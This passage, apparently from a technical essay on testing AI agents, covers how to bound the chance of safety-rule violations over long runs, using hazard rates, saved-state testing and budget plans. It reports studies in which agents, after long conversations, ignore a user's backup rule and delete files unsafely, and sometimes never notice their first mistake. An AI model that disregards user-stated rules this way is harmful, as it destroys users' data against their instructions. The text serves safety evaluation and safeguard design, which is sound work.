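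A safety claim requires an upper bound on the hazard, whereas the theorem uses a lower bound to show how a small risk adds up. If the hazard is never more than u per step, the chance of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − u)^n. Suppose 300 independent runs of 50 steps are all clean. If the hazard is constant, its 95% upper bound is about 0.02% per step, which gives at most an 18% chance of a violation within 1,000 steps. If the hazard can change between steps, the same runs don't rule out an agent that always breaks a rule at step 51.

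### Is the hazard constant in practice?

In *BLINDSPOT*, the share of unsafe runs grew more slowly with depth than it would under a constant hazard per turn. GPT-4o acted unsafely in 5% of runs with a limit of one turn. At that rate, 19% of runs would be unsafe within four turns and 34% within eight, but the observed figures were 11% and 17%. For Mistral Large 3, a constant hazard would give 55% and 80%, compared with the observed 35% and 47%.

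This doesn't show that the agents became more careful as they went on, because runs that end early lower the total and the tasks may also differ in risk. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 10% at every step and the other half have none. The average hazard is 5% at the first step. By step 21, most of the risky runs have already gone wrong, and the average hazard among the remaining runs is only about 1%. The agent hasn't changed, and a risky task still has a hazard of 10% at every step.

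A constant hazard for each task can therefore look like a falling hazard for the whole set. A tester can partly check for this by running each task many times and estimating its hazard separately. The average hazard could also fall while the risk on some tasks rises, if enough other runs fail early.

### The same request after a longer history

Shen and colleagues tested directly whether a longer history makes a violation more likely. In one of their 103 scenarios, the user asks the agent to delete a file but to make a backup first. Later, the user asks it to resume the task. The team varied whether a long conversation on other subjects came in between and whether the user repeated the backup rule. They ran each scenario five times under each condition.

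| Conversation in between | Rule repeated? | GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 12.4% |

The long conversation and the missing reminder had no visible effect separately, but together they made unsafe completion about 12 times as common. The other six models had rates between 8.9% and 31.1% under the combined condition, but the pattern was not always as clear. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was unsafe in 17.5% of runs with a long conversation even when it had a reminder.

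The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens. The full rule was still in the context window, but the agent didn't apply it. This is a different problem from losing an instruction in a summary, and it can occur much sooner.

The result also makes it harder to treat every step as another copy of the same loop body. Given the same total and next price, the basket loop does the same thing on its second pass as on its two-hundredth. An agent uses the same model at every step, but the model's input includes a growing history. If the agent deletes a file safely at step 3, that shows how it handled the request after that history, but may be weak evidence of how it would handle the same request an hour later.

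In all four conditions, the agent had at most five model calls to finish the resumed task. A tester who counted only those calls would put all four at the same depth, even though one had 12 times the violation rate of the others. A better record would include the length of the history and the distance between a rule and the action it governs.

Developers can reduce this dependence on history. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard that stores each safety rule when the user states it, adds the relevant rules to later requests, and checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs with a long history and no reminder. The rate of unsafe completions for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, fell from 31.1% to 1.9%.

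Repeating the rules makes a late step more like the early steps that a short test covers. Checking each action gives stronger protection, because the hazard of breaking a rule is zero at any depth if the harness enforces that rule correctly. In this safeguard, however, a language model decides which messages contain rules and which rules apply to a request, so the harness doesn't check any rule that the model misses.

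### Starting tests in the middle of a run

Running an agent for 1,000 steps hundreds of times is expensive. A tester could instead start new tests from states saved partway through some runs, as in the search for a rare path. This resembles a proof by k-induction, with tests from the beginning as the base case and tests from the saved states as the inductive step.

Saved states can miss rare states because they include only those that some run has reached, whereas the inductive step covers even unreachable ones. The conclusion also gets weaker as runs get longer, unlike a proof's. If a run that is still safe has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each block of 50 steps, its chance of breaking one over 1,000 steps (20 blocks) is about 18%.

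This calculation is correct only if the 1% rate holds in every block. A tester can measure the rate for steps 51 to 100 by running the agent from states saved at step 50. Using the same rate for steps 501 to 550 assumes that an agent at step 500 is in much the same position as one at step 50, and the experiment with long histories gives good reason to doubt that. A tester could save states at steps 50, 100, 200 and 400 and compare the violation rates over the next 50 steps. Similar rates would make it more plausible that the rate stays the same after step 450, but they wouldn't prove it.

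The saved states must also resemble those in real use. Shen and colleagues built theirs by hand, inserting conversations about subjects such as the literature of Kyoto between the original request and the later one. This isolates the effect of history well, but the 12.4% figure doesn't measure how often users' own conversations would cause a violation. A history of the agent's own tool calls might have a larger or smaller effect than unrelated chat.

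It's better to let the agent reach the states itself, on tasks sampled from real use, and then choose among the runs at random. A tester who picks only tidy histories will probably leave out those with hidden mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that had one. Choosing only runs that look dangerous would bias the result in the other direction. An estimate of the first violation should exclude runs in which the agent has already broken a rule, though these may be useful for studying what happens next.

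A saved state must include the environment as well as the history. *BLINDSPOT* can save both and then try a different action from that point, such as asking for approval before sharing a report. Asif and colleagues report the branches they ran separately from those whose outcomes they only estimated. Only branches that have been run can count as tests of the agent.

As with repeated requests, a hundred tests from five saved states may provide little more evidence than five tests. If the developer changes the model or the harness, the new version might never reach the old states, or might reach worse ones, so the tester should collect new states after a major change.

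### How to spend 10,000 steps

Suppose a tester can run 10,000 steps in total, either as 1,000 runs of 10 steps or as 100 runs of 100. The table compares the chance of seeing at least one violation with each option, under three assumptions about the hazard. For simplicity, every run lasts until its limit unless the agent breaks a rule first.

| Hazard at each step | 1,000 runs of 10 steps | 100 runs of 100 steps |
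|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.01% throughout | 63% | 63% |
| Falling: 0.01% for ten steps, then zero | 63% | 10% |
| Rising: zero for 50 steps, then 0.02% | 0% | 63% |

With a constant hazard, only the total number of steps matters. Both plans give the agent 10,000 chances to break a rule, so the probability of seeing no violation is 0.9999^10,000 for each. With the falling hazard, the long runs spend 90% of their steps where no violation can happen. With the rising hazard, the short runs always stop before violations become possible, so adding more of them wouldn't help.

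The plans also support different claims if no run contains a violation. The short runs then give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of a violation within 10 steps, and the long runs give a bound of 3.0% within 100 steps. If the hazard is constant, the two bounds are equivalent. If it isn't, the short runs provide no bound for steps 11 to 100, and the long runs' upper bound for the first 10 steps is still 3.0%, ten times that of the short runs.

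Mixing short and long runs protects against choosing the wrong plan. With 500 runs of 10 steps and 50 runs of 100 steps, the chance of seeing a violation is 63% for the constant hazard, 42% for the falling one and 39% for the rising one. For the falling and rising hazards, the mixture is worse than the best plan but much better than the worst.

The same number of steps can cost more in long runs than in short ones, because each step's input includes the history so far. If each step adds the same amount of text, 100 runs of 100 steps send about nine times as much text to the model as 1,000 runs of 10. Summarizing the history and discounts for repeated text can reduce the difference in cost. Short runs also let the tester try 1,000 different tasks instead of 100, which matters if the risk varies more between tasks than between steps.

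The choice of n should also depend on when the agent's situation changes. If the harness first summarizes the history around step 120, runs of 100 steps miss the summary just as runs of 10 do. The tester could instead do 40 runs of 250 steps for the same total number of steps. If all 40 were clean, the upper bound on the chance of a violation within 250 steps would be no tighter than 7.2%, but the runs would include the steps after the summary. The tester could also save the state just after each summary and start extra runs there, where a lost instruction would be most likely to show.
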